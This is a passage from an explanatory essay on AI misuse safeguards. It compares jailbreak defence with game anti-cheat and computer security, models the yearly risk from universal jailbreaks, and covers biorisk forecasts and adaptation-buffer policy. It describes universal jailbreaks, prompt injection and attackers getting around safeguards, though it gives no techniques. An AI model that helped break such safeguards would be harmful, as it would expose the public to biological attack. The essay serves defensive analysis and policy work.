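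A console maker can separate what hobbyists want from what pirates want, as Microsoft did by blocking retail games in developer mode. But a penetration tester and a criminal want the same help from a model, so the provider has to rely on knowing who the user is, which fails if a criminal uses a stolen login.

A permitted route is easier to defend where legitimate uses can be separated from harmful ones. For example, a provider could let a student ask how vaccines work but not how to modify a virus. When professional work is itself dangerous, a permitted route makes access fairer but also gives attackers another way to get access.

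### Publish how often defenses fail

EA's monthly figures for Battlefield 6 let outsiders see how quickly cheat makers recovered from an update. AI companies could publish how long a new model lasted before someone found a universal jailbreak, how long the jailbreak worked, and how many accounts used it.

Reporting results separately for each field would help, because an average can hide a weakness. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with the earlier Grok 4.3. In the expert test, the number of universal jailbreaks for biological threats fell from 10 to zero, but the number in each of the other four fields was similar or higher.

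A company's own figures can't establish whether its defenses work, because they depend on its definitions, as EA's did. Jailbreaks are even harder to count than cheating, because a cheater's opponents can see suspicious play and report it, but often the only person who sees a jailbroken answer is the one who wanted it. Outside testing is therefore more important for AI models than for games.

Publishing the results of such tests could direct attackers to the weakest model. Timm and colleagues named the models and their estimated prices but shared the full transcripts privately with the companies. A determined attacker could probably have identified the weak models anyway, since random combinations of mostly public techniques had already broken them for a few hundred dollars or less. Customers and governments are less likely to run such tests themselves, so they gain more from publication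 than attackers do.

### Is computer security a good comparison?

Williams-King and colleagues think AI developers are repeating old mistakes in computer security. They compare the search for jailbreaks with the search for zero-day exploits, attacks that defenders have never seen before. They also compare prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions, with memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to change values in a program's memory. Memory corruption attacks often make the computer treat data as instructions. A language model has a similar weakness because it reads the developer's instructions and the user's message as one piece of text.

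Programmers spent decades patching memory errors without getting rid of them. The lasting solutions were programming languages that prevent such errors and mathematical proofs that a program contains none. Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning against AI models until developers design safety in from the start. *Security Mindset* similarly argues that a system won't be secure unless its designers set out to make it so.

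Their prediction looks about half right so far. The UK's AI Security Institute was still breaking every system it tested in late 2025, but classifiers added after a model's main training have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is closer to the design they want, but it works only for some subjects.

Williams-King and colleagues also point to research on image classifiers, where about 9,000 papers failed to produce a satisfactory long-term defense. Attackers in that field usually had access to the model's parameters, which people attacking a hosted model don't have. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has suggested this access may have made the problem too difficult, though he thinks securing language models may be even harder.

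Others doubt that security is the right model for AI safety at all. According to a summary of his essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope thinks machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security, just as people don't raise children with a security mindset. Pope is mainly discussing whether AI systems will themselves look for ways around their training. His objection applies much less to jailbreaks, because human attackers do search defenses for weak points.

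*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) takes a middle position. It describes safety work as focusing on the harmful consequences of a failure, and security work as focusing on protecting particular parts of a system. This distinction helps explain the dispute over Fable 5, whose jailbreak was a security failure but had done little harm.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) concludes that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. It argues that technical advances alone can't guarantee safety, and that economics, regulation and repeated rounds of finding and fixing flaws also have a role. The histories of anti-cheat and satellite television support this conclusion, although Riot and DirecTV could tolerate losing many of those rounds.

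An AI provider can't easily set a trap like the one Valve used in Dota 2, because jailbreakers and honest customers both send ordinary text. *SoK* found that extra defenses may do little to secure modern models, while causing more wrongful refusals and using more computing power.

That result depends on the model and the attack. In SecureBio's test of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. A company has to measure both the attacks it stops and the legitimate requests it blocks.

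### When one success is too many

Anti-cheat can be judged by how often it fails, because a player who meets a cheater in 1% of matches can still enjoy the other 99%. That measure isn't enough for safeguards against biological weapons, because a single failure could cause an epidemic.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase would add an expected 12,000 deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. According to the report, the estimate is very uncertain, and protective measures could greatly reduce the risk.

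*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and found similar results. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems.

These forecasts may be too high. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a later trial that measured how much AI helped people with laboratory work, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. But even a much lower risk would matter when a single success could kill more than a million people.

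### A simple model of exposure

Suppose universal jailbreaks for a hosted model come one at a time. Each works for *L* days, and the model is then safe for *T* days until someone finds the next one. The model is open to misuse for *L*/(*T* + *L*) of the time. If each open day carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophic use, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year with *n* open days is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

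| Days each jailbreak works (*L*) | Safe days before the next (*T*) | Share of time open | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 17% | 84% |
| 3 | 30 | 9% | 3% | 28% |
| 3 | 300 | 1% | 0.4% | 4% |

Fixing jailbreaks ten times faster cuts the yearly risk from 17% to 3%. Also making jailbreaks ten times rarer cuts it to 0.4%. In this model, only the ratio of *L* to *T* matters, so a jailbreak that works for 30 days after 300 safe days creates the same risk as one that works for 3 days after 30 safe days.

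The 0.1% is only an illustration and is probably far too high. If a model without working safeguards raised the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, as in the bioterrorism estimate, the daily risk would be about 0.002%. The additional 12,000 expected deaths a year would fall to about 6,000 in the first row of the table, 1,100 in the second and 120 in the third.

The model leaves out several things that could make the real risk higher:

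- **Private jailbreaks.** Suppose a small group keeps one working all year, and the daily risk from that group is only a hundredth as large as the risk from a public jailbreak. This alone adds almost 0.4% a year, which doubles the risk in the table's last row.
- **Other models.** If four equally capable hosted models are each open 9% of the time, independently of one another, at least one is open 32% of the time. An open-weight model with the same ability is always open.
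- **Patience.** Someone who has planned an attack can wait for the next jailbreak. If a new one appears every month, fixing each within three days may not reduce the risk tenfold.
- **Saved answers.** People can keep using dangerous instructions after the provider fixes the jailbreak that produced them.

Short gaps in safeguards could also be less dangerous than the model implies. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical amateur who needs an AI model's help repeatedly over weeks or months. Its method estimates how much time safeguards add to such a project and how many people would give up as a result.

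For example, suppose the project takes 60 requests and the attacker makes three a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer estimates how many people would persist for 60 days instead of 20, and multiplies their chance of success by the expected damage. The delay includes time lost to account bans.

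Clymer and colleagues then simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the level the developer considered acceptable, so a developer that fixed the problem or restricted the model within one month would have acted in time. The developer in their example also updates its defenses every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on black markets when an amateur could afford them.

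That result depends on attacks being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The calculation is still more useful than a count of jailbreaks, because a company has to state how quickly someone could turn access into harm.

### Using delay to prepare

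Denuvo's delay is valuable because most of a game's sales come early, but instructions for making a dangerous virus may be just as useful to an attacker ten years later. Delaying access to them helps in the long run only if people use the time to make an attack harder or less deadly.

The policy researcher Helen Toner builds a strategy around this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out massively harmful attacks, but doubts that governments can indefinitely keep the necessary abilities from them. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. She says something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

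Toner contrasts this with nuclear weapons. If bomb makers needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no equally lasting bottleneck if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling.

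Toner therefore uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and that ability becoming widely available. Governments and companies could use this time to help power and water suppliers improve their computer security, or to build new defensive tools into common software before attackers get the same abilities. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, develop treatments that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in either field.

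*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for reducing the harm that a widely available ability can do, because limiting access blocks beneficial uses and gets harder as more developers become able to build advanced models. Both proposals still allow for safeguards. Toner supports keeping the most advanced models private for a while, since this lengthens the buffer.

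Open-weight models trail hosted ones by three to seven months. That may be enough time to fix many software flaws, but probably not to develop a new antiviral drug and build factories to produce it. Toner accepts that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together.

Toner also suggests gaining time by forecasting dangerous abilities before models have them. Companies already test whether their models help people with the steps in making biological weapons. When she wrote, Toner thought those tests gave a clear enough warning to start preparing for models that help novices make known viruses. A government that starts then can order protective equipment and improve DNA screening before the first such model comes out, whether or not that model's safeguards later fail.
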